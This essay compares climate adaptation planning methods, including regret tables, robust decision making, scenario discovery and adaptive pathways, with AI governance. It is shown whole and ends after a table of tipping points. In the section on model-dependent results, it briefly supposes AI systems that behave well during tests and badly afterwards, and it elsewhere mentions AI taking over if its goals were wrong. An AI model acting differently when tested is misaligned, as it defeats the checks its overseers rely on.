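# No-regret measures and adaptive policy pathways: what AI governance can take from climate adaptation planning

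## Deep uncertainty, regret and no-regret measures

Climate adaptation prepares for the effects of a changing climate, such as higher seas, heavier rain and longer droughts, while mitigation tries to limit the change itself by cutting emissions. Adaptation is hard to plan because a sea wall or a reservoir may stand for a century, and nobody knows how far the sea will rise or how much rain will fall in that time. Over the past quarter-century, planners and decision theorists have developed methods for deciding what to do despite this uncertainty. The simplest is to look for no-regret measures, whose benefits exceed their costs in every future considered, including the one in which the feared change never comes. A more elaborate method is the adaptive policy pathway, a plan that lays out alternative sequences of measures and sets in advance the conditions for moving from one measure to the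 next.

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy faces a similar problem. Governments have to settle on laws, institutions and safeguards while specialists disagree by decades about when highly capable systems will arrive, and at least as much about the harm they could do. Some writers on AI governance want to borrow climate planners' methods. Others think these methods would fail because AI moves too fast or because a single mistake could be irreversible. Both groups use terms from decision theory and official climate guidance, several of which have more than one meaning.

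### Deep uncertainty

To size its storm drains, a town can look up decades of rainfall records and work out how often a given downpour occurs. The town does not know next year's weather, but it knows the odds, and nobody on the council disputes the records.

Under deep uncertainty, such odds are missing or disputed. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study of long-term policymaking, gives an influential definition, under which uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes. A council that must choose between two experts' conflicting models therefore faces deep uncertainty, even if each expert is confident in their own.

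One sea wall can raise all three problems. Scientists may disagree about how the system works, such as how an ice sheet breaks up. Even if they settle that, they may put different probabilities on a metre of sea-level rise by the end of the century. And residents who want their houses protected may value a salt marsh in front of the wall much less than conservationists do, a disagreement that more research on ice would not resolve.

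The idea has since grown into a field. The open-access volume *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) collects methods for designing strategic plans under these conditions and describes what helps and hinders their use in practice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has increasingly drawn on the field. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) recounts this trend and argues that the concepts are useful to the panel because they let it report policy-relevant findings even when scientists have low confidence in them.

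These methods replace a procedure that planners call "predict, then act". An analyst forecasts the future, or assigns probabilities to several futures, and then calculates which policy does best on that forecast. This works well for storm drains with a good rainfall record, and RAND accepts that using probabilities is rigorous when they come from measured frequencies. *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008) gives two reasons why the procedure works less well for a changing climate. First, infrastructure built today has to cope with a wide range of climates within its lifetime, so design would be harder and construction more expensive even if the forecast were correct. Second, the forecasts disagree too much for an engineer to design to the output of one climate model, and the missing information is unlikely to arrive soon.

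Relying on predictions under these conditions can also cause political problems. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that it can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. If a policy follows from a forecast, anyone who dislikes the policy has a reason to attack the forecast. People then argue about what will happen instead of what to do, and nobody can settle that argument in time.

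The alternative is to start from the decision. Planners ask which actions available today would serve their aims across many plausible futures, and they postpone, perhaps indefinitely, the question of which future is coming. RAND calls a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of such futures and as judged by people with different values. A future counts as plausible only if nothing now known refutes it, so physics, accounting identities and well-supported judgments about growth rates all rule out some futures.

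Robustness is also not the right aim for everyone. RAND grants that an entrepreneur who would rather go bankrupt than stay small, and so cares about the few futures with enormous gains, should look for a different kind of strategy. The case for robustness depends on the view that most public policymakers worry more about the downside.

### Regret and the sea wall

"Reasonably well, compared with the alternatives" needs a measure, and the usual one is regret. The regret of a choice, in a given future, is how much worse it turns out than the best choice for that future. The idea goes back to the statistician L. J. Savage, whose work of 1950 RAND follows. Where the outcomes are costs, the definition is:

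regret of option *a* in future *f* = cost of *a* in *f* − lowest cost of any option in *f*

A hypothetical coastal town can keep maintaining its old wall, build a modest wall with foundations strong enough for the town to raise it later, or build a full barrier at once. The table gives the total cost of each option, construction plus flood damage, in millions.

| Option | Low sea-level rise | Middle rise | High rise |
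|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the old wall | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Modest wall, raised later if necessary | 20 | 25 | 70 |
| Full barrier | 80 | 80 | 80 |

An option's regret in each column is its cost minus the cost of the cheapest option in that column. If the sea rises little, the cheapest option is maintaining the old wall, at 0. The modest wall is cheapest in both the middle case, at 25, and the high case, at 70.

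| Option | Regret, low rise | Regret, middle rise | Regret, high rise | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain the old wall | 0 | 15 | 130 | 130 |
| Modest wall, raised later if necessary | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Full barrier | 80 | 55 | 10 | 80 |

A town that wants to minimize its worst possible regret builds the modest wall, because the most it can regret is spending 20 million on a wall it didn't need. This choice follows Savage's minimax regret rule.

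Now suppose a consultant assigns probabilities of 0.8 to the low rise, 0.15 to the middle and 0.05 to the high. An option's expected cost is the sum of its costs in the three futures, each multiplied by the probability of that future.

- Maintain the old wall: 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.05 × 200 = 16
- Modest wall: 0.8 × 20 + 0.15 × 25 + 0.05 × 70 = 23.25
- Full barrier: 80 in every future, so 80

On these numbers, the town should leave the old wall alone. The two rules disagree because only one of them uses the probabilities, not because one measures regret and the other cost. Weighted by the consultant's probabilities, the regrets come to 8.75, 16 and 72.75, which puts the options in the same order, and the same distance apart, as expected cost does.

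The choice therefore depends on how far the town trusts the consultant. RAND suggests testing any analysis that contains probabilities by asking how different they would have to be before the conclusion changed. If the middle case stays at 0.15 and probability moves from the low case to the high one, the modest wall becomes the cheaper choice once the high case passes 0.098. The town should therefore keep the old wall if it puts the chance of a high rise at one in twenty, but build the modest wall if it puts the chance at one in ten. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot tell which of those two estimates is closer to the truth.

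RAND lists several problems with Savage's rule that Savage himself described. The rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. In the example, it picks the modest wall whether the chance of a high rise is one in ten or one in a million, and paying 20 million to avoid a one-in-a-million loss of 130 million would be absurd. When a group uses the rule, a view counts equally however few people hold it, and participants can steer the result by misreporting the weight they give to each future. RAND's own method therefore looks for strategies whose regret stays small over a wide range of futures, rather than applying Savage's rule strictly. It then describes the futures in which the chosen strategy does badly, so that decision-makers can see which risks they are accepting.

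The example also makes the modest wall look too good, because its figure of 70 under a high rise assumes that the town notices the rise and raises the wall before the worst floods. On that assumption, the full barrier costs more than the modest wall in all three columns, so no set of probabilities could justify it. If the work takes too long and damage pushes the figure to 180, the barrier, at 80, becomes the best option for a high rise. The worst regrets are then 120 for maintenance, 100 for the modest wall and 80 for the barrier, so Savage's rule picks the barrier. Only one cell has changed, and it depends on lead time, the time from the decision to act until the measure works. The table would be even less adequate if one of the possible losses were impossible to recover from.

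Real appraisals use the same arithmetic. *Practical Techniques for Valuing Adaptive Capacity in FCERM Options Appraisal*, a paper on flood and coastal erosion risk management, works through a case study with a decision tree and includes an "opportunity loss (regret) table" in millions of pounds. Linquiti and Vonortas (2012), in *The Value of Flexibility in Adapting to Climate Change*, studied a contrast like the one between the barrier and the wall with stronger foundations. They simulated four ways of defending a coast, two that fixed the whole design in the first year and two that left room for adjustment as the sea rose. Economists call the second kind a real option because the builder pays something now for the ability, but not the obligation, to do more later.

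### Four kinds of measure

Few local authorities draw up regret tables. Most use official guidance, which sorts measures under a few labels. These labels are closely related to the ideas in the table but don't always match them.

A no-regret measure is worth its cost in every future considered. *Identifying Adaptation Options* (UK Climate Impacts Programme, 2007) gives the example of repairing leaking water mains. A water company that mends its pipes loses less treated water in an ordinary year, and the saving grows if droughts become more common. Such measures exist because the present climate already does a good deal of damage. *Early VfM Adaptation Toolkit* (Watkiss, Hunt and Savage, 2014), written for Britain's aid ministry, reports that water-induced disasters in Nepal, especially floods, cost the country about 1.5% of its national income in an average year. Anything that cheaply reduces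 these losses is worth doing with or without further warming. In a set of slides, Hallegatte (2010) classed better building norms and most disaster risk reduction as no-regret measures.

Low-regret measures bring large benefits if they prove necessary and cost little if they don't. UKCIP's example is extra headroom in new developments, meaning room to add ventilation or drainage later if the climate makes it necessary. Hallegatte describes a similar idea as a cheap safety margin and gives Copenhagen's drainage system as an example. The modest wall is also a low-regret measure. It does not pay for itself in every future, since the town wastes 20 million if the rise is low. The town must judge whether 20 million counts as "little", and a poorer town might judge differently.

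Win-win measures reduce climate risk and also serve some other aim. For example, a restored flood plain holds water that would otherwise reach houses and provides habitat for wildlife. The label describes the kind of benefit, not how that benefit varies between futures, so a win-win measure can also have one of the other labels. *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions* (Martin, 2023), a brief for the Scottish Government, reproduces a list from the City of London Corporation that classes green roofs and sustainable drainage on council property as both no-regret and win-win.

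Reversible measures are ones that planners can undo or adjust cheaply if conditions differ from the projections. The European Union's guidance, Climate-ADAPT's *Prioritising adaptation options and selecting preferred ones*, calls them flexible or adaptive management options and includes reversibility among its criteria for choosing between measures. Hallegatte's example is a restrictive land-use plan. A council that forbids building on low ground can lift the ban if the floods never come, but if it allows an estate there and the floods do come, it has to move several hundred households. UKCIP even counts delay as a flexible option, provided the organisation keeps monitoring the risk and building its capacity to act.

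### Where the official definitions differ

The definitions are broadly similar but differ in detail. The IPCC definition, as Watkiss and colleagues quote it, requires net social or economic benefits whether or not human-caused climate change occurs. UKCIP and Climate-ADAPT require that the measure be worthwhile whatever the extent of future change, which is nearly the same requirement if "whatever the extent" includes no change. In 2011 the UK's Adaptation Sub-Committee, an official advisory body, defined no-regret and low-regret measures together, as cost-effective today and "less sensitive" to precise climate projections. Martin, who presents this definition alongside the others, is the source for it here. It is weaker than the others in that it doesn't require a benefit in every future, but stricter in that it also asks for side benefits, or at least no hard trade-offs with other policy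 objectives. For example, a cheap flood defence that ruined a fishery would not meet the committee's definition, even if its benefits still exceeded its costs and it therefore met UKCIP's.

Low-regret is the looser term. Watkiss and colleagues found no agreed definition and listed four candidates, including measures with low costs and high future benefits, measures probably worth doing in today's climate anyway, and measures that are robust or flexible. They also noticed that some studies class as low-regret what others class as high-regret, depending on whether the analyst accounted for uncertainty about the future climate. These disagreements often involve large engineering works.

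The labels vary even within a single document. UKCIP gives "avoiding building in high-risk areas" as a no-regret option and, a page later, restrictions on development in flood-prone areas as a low-regret one. In the City of London list that Martin reproduces, rainwater harvesting is listed as no-regret, low-regret and win-win, depending on whether the authority investigates it, requires it of developers or considers it for gardens and open spaces. There may be good reasons for each entry, but a reader can conclude less from the word "no-regret" in a policy document than it seems to imply.

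The most important difference between the definitions is how they treat opportunity cost, the value of what the same money, land or labour could have done elsewhere. UKCIP, Climate-ADAPT and the City of London define a measure as no-regret if its benefits exceed its costs, without requiring a comparison with other uses of the money. Watkiss and colleagues record a stricter usage, under which a measure that looks no-regret in theory counts only as low-regret if it has opportunity, policy or transaction costs. Their example is climate-smart farming, which often takes some land out of production or requires extra labour at the start.

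A measure that is no-regret by UKCIP's definition can still be certain to carry regret in Savage's sense, because UKCIP's guidance compares the measure with doing nothing, while Savage compares it with the best available option. Suppose a town spends 5 million on mending leaks and saves 8 million, whatever the climate does. The repair is no-regret by UKCIP's definition because it brings a net gain of 3 million in every future. But if the same 5 million would have bought new pumps that save 12 million in every future, for a net gain of 7 million, then by Savage's formula the repair has a regret of 4 million in every future.

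Opportunity cost also helps to explain why nobody has already carried out these measures if they pay for themselves. Watkiss and colleagues found that many have high opportunity costs or bring benefits that fall outside any market, so other projects show a better return on paper. People also lack finance or information, distrust new techniques, or face institutional barriers. An analyst who ignores these barriers will recommend excellent measures that few people adopt.

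CCCEP's *Adaptation in the UK*, from a British research centre for climate economics, looked at four cases and found that a range of no-regret options was available in many cases, and that decision-makers would have to choose between options that could each go badly wrong in only a few. Four cases from one rich country with a temperate climate are thin evidence for a general rule. New, Reckien and colleagues are more cautious in *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2022 assessment. They judge, with medium confidence, that using pathway analysis to find no-regret options has proved a useful starting point under deep uncertainty. They add that there is still no evidence comparing how useful the various methods are to decision-makers.

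### Why AI policy resembles this problem

AI fits all three parts of the definition of deep uncertainty. Researchers have no agreed model of how computing power, data and effort produce capability, and they agree even less about how capability leads to harm. People value the outcomes differently, since a gain in productivity for one person can mean the loss of an occupation for another. Disagreement over likelihood is the easiest to document, because forecasters publish the dates they predict.

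The latest of the prominent dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

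In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, gave much earlier dates for AGI. It forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028, based on about 1,800 forecasters, and the "first general AI system" for October 2032, based on about 1,900. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has forecast a different event, an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement. He put the chance at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's May 2026 article *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*.

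Part of this spread comes from differing definitions. Metaculus users give dates four years apart for two things both called general AI, and a system could build its successor without outperforming the best lawyers and accountants. The forecasters also differ in what they have at stake and in how well their forecasts have matched recent events. Clark's company would profit from the progress he predicts. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to lean towards the earlier dates, though it doesn't establish how far.

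In the sea-wall example, raising the chance from one in twenty to one in ten changed what the town should build. Estimates about AI differ far more. Clark gives his event a chance of about 60% by the end of 2028. Multiplying the institute's two medians gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. These are different events, so the figures do not contradict each other outright, but a government planning around one figure would choose very different measures from a government planning around the other.

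## The case for testing policies across thousands of futures

Robust decision making (RDM) lets a government act without first choosing between forecasts as far apart as these. Analysts run a proposed policy through a computer model under thousands of different assumptions and look for those under which it fails. They then try to fix the policy and test it again. RAND researchers developed the method, and water agencies were among its early users. The fullest application to AI policy so far is a study of automation incentives.

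### How the method works

The analysts and decision-makers first work together to list the uncertainties outside their control, the policy levers available to them, and the measures by which they will judge the result. They also need to describe how the levers and uncertainties combine to produce that result, and this description becomes the computer model.

A small example can show the rest. A hypothetical government wants an agency that can test AI systems for a dangerous capability that no system yet has. It does not know when a system will acquire the capability (any time in the next 20 years) or how long the agency will need to train its inspectors (one to six years). The lever is pay. A slow plan costs 100 million and offers normal public-sector salaries. A fast plan costs 200 million, offers enough to attract experienced people, and halves the training time. The model is a single rule: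 if the capability arrives before the inspectors are ready, the country suffers 2 billion in damage.

Next, the analysts generate futures. Each future has one value for each uncertainty, such as a capability that arrives after four years and inspectors who need five years of training at normal pay. The analysts spread the values evenly over the whole of each range so that they also test unusual combinations. Suppose they generate 2,000 futures this way. The even spread only helps them search the possibilities and doesn't mean that they consider every future equally likely.

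The computer then runs each plan in each future. In the future just described, the slow plan fails because its inspectors are a year late. The fast plan has them ready after two and a half years and succeeds.

Analysts can score the results by counting the share of futures in which a plan meets a target. If the target is to avoid the damage, the slow plan meets it in 82.5% of the futures and the fast plan in about 91%. Analysts can also calculate regret, as in the sea-wall tables. In 175 futures, the fast plan prevents damage that the slow plan would have allowed, and the slow plan has a regret of 1.9 billion in each. In the remaining 1,825, the extra speed changes nothing, and the fast plan has a regret of 100 million, the money wasted on higher salaries. Counting targets met gives a near miss and a disaster the same score, while regret reflects the size of the loss.

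### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

The slow plan fails in 350 of the 2,000 futures. A short description of what those failures have in common would be much more useful to a minister than a list of all 350. Scenario discovery is the step that produces this description.

Analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method, an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher devised to find unusual regions in large datasets. It starts with a box that contains every future. It then tries cutting a thin slice off each side of the box, such as the 5% of futures in which the capability arrives last, or the 5% in which training takes the least time. It keeps the cut that leaves the box with the highest proportion of failures, then repeats the process on the smaller box. The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one poor cut does little harm. The analyst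 then chooses from the resulting series of smaller and smaller boxes.

Two numbers guide the choice:

- coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures
- density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

Coverage shows how much of the problem the box explains. Density shows how reliably the conditions that define the box lead to failure. Three possible boxes for the slow plan have these values:

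| Conditions that define the box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives within 5 years | 500 | 340 | 97% | 68% |
| Capability arrives within 5 years and training takes over 3 | 300 | 260 | 74% | 87% |
| Capability arrives within 3 years and training takes over 3 | 180 | 180 | 51% | 100% |

A government that wanted to miss as few dangers as possible would use the first box and accept that the plan works in about a third of the futures inside it. The third box contains only failures but leaves out almost half of them. The second is a compromise, and it also includes training time, which the government can influence. Analysts usually prefer boxes with few conditions, since people have to remember and argue about those conditions.

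A box is still a crude description. The slow plan fails whenever the capability arrives before training ends, so the boundary between success and failure is a diagonal line on a graph, but a box has only vertical and horizontal sides. The second box therefore includes 40 futures in which the plan works and misses 90 in which it fails. The true rule is easy to see in a model this small, but nobody could see it in a model with a dozen uncertain inputs, where a rough box may be the best description available.

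The final step is to change the policy. Because the second box points to training time, the government tries the fast plan, which cuts the failures from 350 to 175. In all the remaining failures, the capability arrives within three years, and in many of them no plausible salary would get the inspectors ready in time. The government could look for another option, such as borrowing staff from AI companies, or it could knowingly accept the risk. Analysts and officials repeat the cycle until they find an acceptable policy or run out of ideas.

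### A water agency in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, east of Los Angeles, is the usual example of the method in real planning. The area draws on groundwater, recycled water and imports from northern California. The agency's existing long-term plan relied on more recycling and more underground storage. In a 2010 study, Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND tested this plan by simulating the region's supply and demand under many combinations of climate and other conditions. They counted the costs of providing water and of running short.

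Scenario discovery traced the plan's expensive failures to three conditions: a large fall in rainfall, a bigger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected, and less rain soaking into the region's aquifer. Most people would call only the first a drought. A planning exercise built around "wet" and "dry" scenarios could easily have missed the other two, along with the advice that the agency should be as concerned about imported water and how much rain reaches the aquifer as about local weather.

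Lempert and Groves then tested staged versions of the plan, which the agency could revise as conditions became clearer. In one of them, the agency expanded groundwater storage and recycling sooner, watched the balance of supply and demand, and invested further in efficiency and storm-water capture if it saw shortages coming. These versions led to high costs in fewer simulated futures than the original plan.

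A count of simulated futures doesn't show how much the agency's chance of a costly failure fell, because that depends on how likely the dry futures are. It also doesn't show that the agency did better in practice than it would have with an ordinary forecast.

### Automation policy in thousands of futures

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) used the method to examine how a government could sustain economic growth without letting inequality rise too far as AI spreads. One concern was that competition between the United States and China could spread AI through the economy before anyone had worked out a coherent policy.

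Sytsma's model separates two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation displaces human labour, as when a warehouse replaces its packers with robots. Vertical automation improves a process that machines already perform, as when the same warehouse makes its robots faster. A government can encourage or discourage each kind, and Sytsma combined these incentives and disincentives into 81 packages.

He ran the packages through thousands of scenarios, varying inputs including the rate of automation, the improvement in productivity and the degree to which tasks complement one another. Complementarity matters because a firm may automate nine steps of a job and still have to wait for a person to do the tenth. If tasks depend heavily on each other, the remaining human work limits how much the economy gains.

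Sytsma judged the packages by growth in income and inequality, by their regret, and by their robustness, which he defines as the probability of achieving the desired outcomes across scenarios. In a study of this kind, that probability is a share of the simulated futures, like the 82.5% for the slow inspection plan. It would be a probability in the everyday sense only if the analyst had drawn the futures in proportion to their real likelihood, which nobody knows.

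His clearest result is that all of the best-performing packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the policy objective. This comes close to identifying a no-regret measure, but it is a weaker claim because a package can rank among the best over thousands of futures and still do harm in some of them.

He found no such general answer for horizontal automation. A government could support it strongly alongside vertical automation or hold it back somewhat, and which works better depends mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads through the economy without help. Scenario discovery is meant to produce this sort of result. Two officials who disagree about AI in general can at least ask which of these conditions they disagree about and what evidence would settle it.

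The range of workable policies also depends on the growth target. Several packages could deliver moderate growth, but far fewer worked as Sytsma raised the target. Growth large enough to change which countries lead the world economy required increasingly specific technological conditions and policy choices, even if the government tolerated more inequality. A government that sets such a target therefore risks missing it if the technology develops differently.

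Sytsma suggests that policymakers consider strong incentives for vertical automation and moderate limits on the expansion of horizontal automation, especially if they want to at least maintain historical growth while managing inequality. They could use existing taxes, professional standards and labour organisations. This policy depends on telling the two kinds of automation apart within a firm or industry, and Sytsma calls for better ways to do so. Suppose an insurer buys software that speeds up its automated claims system and also lets it dismiss forty clerks. A tax office would have to decide whether to reward or discourage the purchase.

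### Proposals to model AI governance

Advocates of the method want to apply it well beyond automation. Some favour agent-based models, which simulate how governments, companies, campaign groups and users interact when each follows its own rules. Such a model could cover futures ranging from companies racing ahead without safeguards to governments agreeing on strict rules. A search algorithm would then discard any policy that another policy matches or beats on every measure. Officials would choose from those that remained, and could see how much growth they were giving up for how much safety. In a conventional analysis, somebody decides in advance how much growth to trade for safety and uses that judgement to combine the two into a single score.

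AI policy organisations could also use a shared model to test their own plans. If China blockaded Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, good advice in Washington would depend on whether the chip factories survived, whether the United States had stockpiled chips, and whether the Dutch government was willing to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Ten such yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for an organisation to discuss one by one. With a model, its staff could find the few conditions under which their preferred advice would be wrong and prepare an alternative for those.

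A shared model would create new problems. Organisations that now make different mistakes might all start to make the same one. An AI company could use a public model to predict what its critics would do next. And officials who wanted a recommendation might not welcome several thousand scenarios and a chart of trade-offs.

Sytsma's study applies this kind of modelling to AI governance. It simulates futures, scores policies by regret and searches for robust ones. Some advocates overlook it when they say they know of nobody doing such work, though their case is stronger for catastrophic risks. The outcomes Sytsma describes are income and inequality, and a study that measures only those cannot lower a policy's score for making a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI more likely.

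### Results that depend on the model

Critics can fairly object that the results depend on what the analysts put in, and that running a wrong model 2,000 times produces 2,000 wrong answers. Even when the model is right, the analysts' choice of futures can easily skew the results, as the inspection example shows. If they had allowed the dangerous capability up to 40 years to arrive instead of 20, the slow plan would fail in about 9% of the futures instead of 17.5%. The rate would drop only because they had added many futures in which the inspectors have plenty of time.

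This problem affects scenario discovery less. With the longer range, each of the three boxes contains half as many futures and half as many failures, so every coverage and density figure in the table stays the same. The slow plan is still likely to fail if the capability comes within five years and training takes more than three. Users of the method should therefore trust the conditions it finds more than the percentage of futures in which a policy succeeds.

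Neither result accounts for factors missing from the model. The inspection model assumes that trained inspectors will catch the danger. If AI systems behaved well during tests and badly afterwards, both plans could fail in futures that the analysts had marked as successes, and no choice of ranges would reveal the problem.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a second study by the same economist, also shows this problem. It compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can fully replace workers and researchers and can be copied as needed. Sytsma ran the model many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The agent economy grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6, and by 2045 it was about 3.6 times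 as large.

Sytsma himself calls the faster growth "unsurprising". In his model, human population growth limits the tool economy but not the agent economy. He also assumes in every run that the autonomous systems are safe, do what people want and enter the economy successfully, and he presents the figures as an upper bound on the possible gains. The simulations cannot show whether a government should permit autonomous AI, because they leave out the main reason for hesitating. Sytsma does estimate that safety, stability or a fairer distribution would need to bring benefits of between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on attitudes to risk, to make up for the growth forgone.

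Some of the study's other results are harder to guess from its assumptions. The tool economy grew faster in about 2% of the runs, but only when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Sytsma also used a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the runs into groups to find the inputs that best explain the differences between runs. The two that mattered most were how many AI agents a given amount of computing power could support and how much the economy invested in computing power. A reader who doubts the 3.8 points can start by checking the assumptions about these two inputs.

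Defenders of robust decision making (RDM) reply that they use the model to work out what would have to be true for a policy to fail, not to predict what will happen. People can then check those conditions against other evidence. If experts disagree about how the world works, analysts can also run several models and keep the policies that perform well in all of them.

The reply is convincing for water, where engineers have long records of rainfall and river flow and understand well how a reservoir empties. It is fairly convincing for automation, since economists have at least built and debated growth models for decades. It is weakest for AI catastrophes, because nobody has a tested model of how a company's safety practices, a rival's behaviour and a system's abilities combine to cause one. An analyst could invent such a model and use it to find ways a policy could fail, quite possibly including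 a danger that others had missed. But a government would be unwise to rely on a policy because it survived every run, since nobody would know how hard the test was.

Planners can also explore futures without equations. RAND (2025) describes a workshop on AI governance built around backcasting, in which participants imagine themselves in a future they would like and describe how the world got there. The organisers worried that AI might change society so much that people would struggle to imagine the result, so they added a long historical perspective. The same worry applies to simulations, because somebody has to imagine an uncertainty before an analyst can give it a range.

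### When to bring in probabilities

Other critics think the method ignores useful information about how likely each future is. In the inspection example, it tests the plan against a capability that arrives next year and one that arrives in 2045, and treats the two alike. Few specialists consider them equally likely, and a government with limited money would want to know which one to spend more on preparing for.

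The philosopher Toby Ord makes a strong case for planning with probabilities in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, although he isn't arguing against RDM. He is writing about when transformative AI will arrive. He loosely defines this as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. He thinks people should adopt a broad probability distribution that covers both near and distant dates instead of arguing over which is right. Well-informed people disagree widely, so anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume almost all the others are mistaken. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

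Ord adds that forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, is known for expecting very capable AI soon. He considers 2028 the single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval extends beyond 2050. Ord converts this forecast into American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

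A practitioner of RDM could agree with nearly all of Ord's argument up to this point. Ord rejects planning around a single best guess. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to resolve, because by then only crude responses would be left. He compares officials who choose whichever credible date suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't.

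He differs in using the probabilities to decide how much to spend on each possibility. One of his examples is a book about AI risk, which he thinks needs about five years to be written, be published and have an effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years at about one in five. The book therefore keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have if there were certainly enough time, and it may still be the best use of the author's effort. A table of regrets would show the book as wasted in some futures and valuable in others, but without probabilities the author cannot tell whether the risk is worth taking.

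Ord's advice on how to divide effort, also published by Forethought, is that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He suspects that professionals who already work on AI risk make the opposite mistake and put too little effort into projects that take five years or more to produce results. Both judgments depend on the relative likelihood of early and late arrivals, which RDM does not provide.

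It can make use of it, though, once the simulations are done. In the inspection example, the capability arrives within five years in 500 of the futures, and the fast plan prevents the damage in 165 of these, or 33%. It does so in only 10 of the other 1,500, or about 0.7%. Let *q* be the chance that the capability arrives within five years. If the sampled futures are representative within each of these two groups, the extra 100 million for the fast plan is worth spending when:

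2,000 million × (0.33 × *q* + 0.007 × (1 − *q*)) > 100 million

This holds when *q* is greater than about 13%. A government that accepts Ord's estimate of one in five should choose the fast plan, and one that believes the chance is one in ten should keep the slow plan. Ord's figure refers to a far more powerful kind of AI than the one in the example, so a person who accepts it would probably give the lesser capability a higher chance. Officials only have to decide whether *q* is above or below about 13%, without having to agree on a date or a whole distribution.

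Introducing the probabilities this late lets sceptics and believers accept the same simulations and see exactly where they disagree. But it may also lead an analyst to spend months on futures that almost everyone considers very unlikely.

Probabilities of arrival dates also address only one of the uncertainties. The damage figure of 2 billion was an assumption too. If the damage were 10 billion, the fast plan would be worth its cost whenever *q* exceeded about 1%, so Ord and the sceptic who says one in ten would both choose it despite their disagreement about timing. The government would instead have to estimate how much harm the capability could do, which it can't do from a distribution over dates, however broad.

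## The case for acting in stages with signposts and trigger points

A government that can't judge how soon a danger will arrive, or how much harm it would do, can take the first steps of a plan now, prepare the later ones, and write down what evidence would make it take them. In the California study, the staged plans did better only because the simulated water agency noticed shortages coming. Much of the work on staged planning is about how to notice a danger in time to act.

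Military planners were among the first to set this out as a method. Around the end of the Cold War, RAND developed assumption-based planning for the United States Army. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could plausibly fail during its lifetime. An army that expects to fight overseas might assume that an ally will open its ports. It can sign a treaty to make that more likely and buy ships that can unload on a beach in case the ally refuses. It also chooses signposts, which are indicators that the assumption is weakening, such as falling support for the alliance in the ally's opinion polls.

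In 2001, Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave adapted these ideas to public policy, in a method now known as dynamic adaptive planning. A government starts with a basic plan and asks what could make it fail. It fixes the near-certain problems immediately, hedges against the less certain ones, and attaches a signpost to each remaining weakness. Each signpost has a trigger point, the value at which a prepared action must start. The action may correct the plan, protect it, or take advantage of unexpected good news. If events go beyond what the government has prepared for, it reassesses the whole plan.

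Dynamic adaptive planning protects one basic plan, but a coast that could face either half a metre or two metres of sea-level rise may need entirely different defences in each case. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) therefore combines dynamic adaptive planning with adaptation pathways, a technique for working out which measures could follow which, and tries the combined method on water management in the Rhine delta in the Netherlands.

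### How planners draw the pathways

Planners begin with an objective, such as keeping a town's chance of flooding below 1 in 1,000 a year. For each possible measure, they then find the adaptation tipping point, the level of change at which the measure no longer meets the objective.

| Measure | Sea-level rise at which it stops meeting the objective |
|---|---|
| Existing walls | 0.3 m |
| Higher walls | 0.6 m |
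| Flood barrier | 1.0 m |
| Larger barrier with locks | 2.0 m |
| Moving homes to higher ground | No limit |

The table gives tipping points in metres of sea level rise rather than years, so experts who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on the table. From today's level, the flood barrier would last a century if the sea rose 10 mm a year and 50 years if it rose 20 mm. Residents who disagree about the objective would still disagree about the table, because anyone willing to accept a 1 in 100 chance of flooding would set higher tipping points for the walls and barriers.

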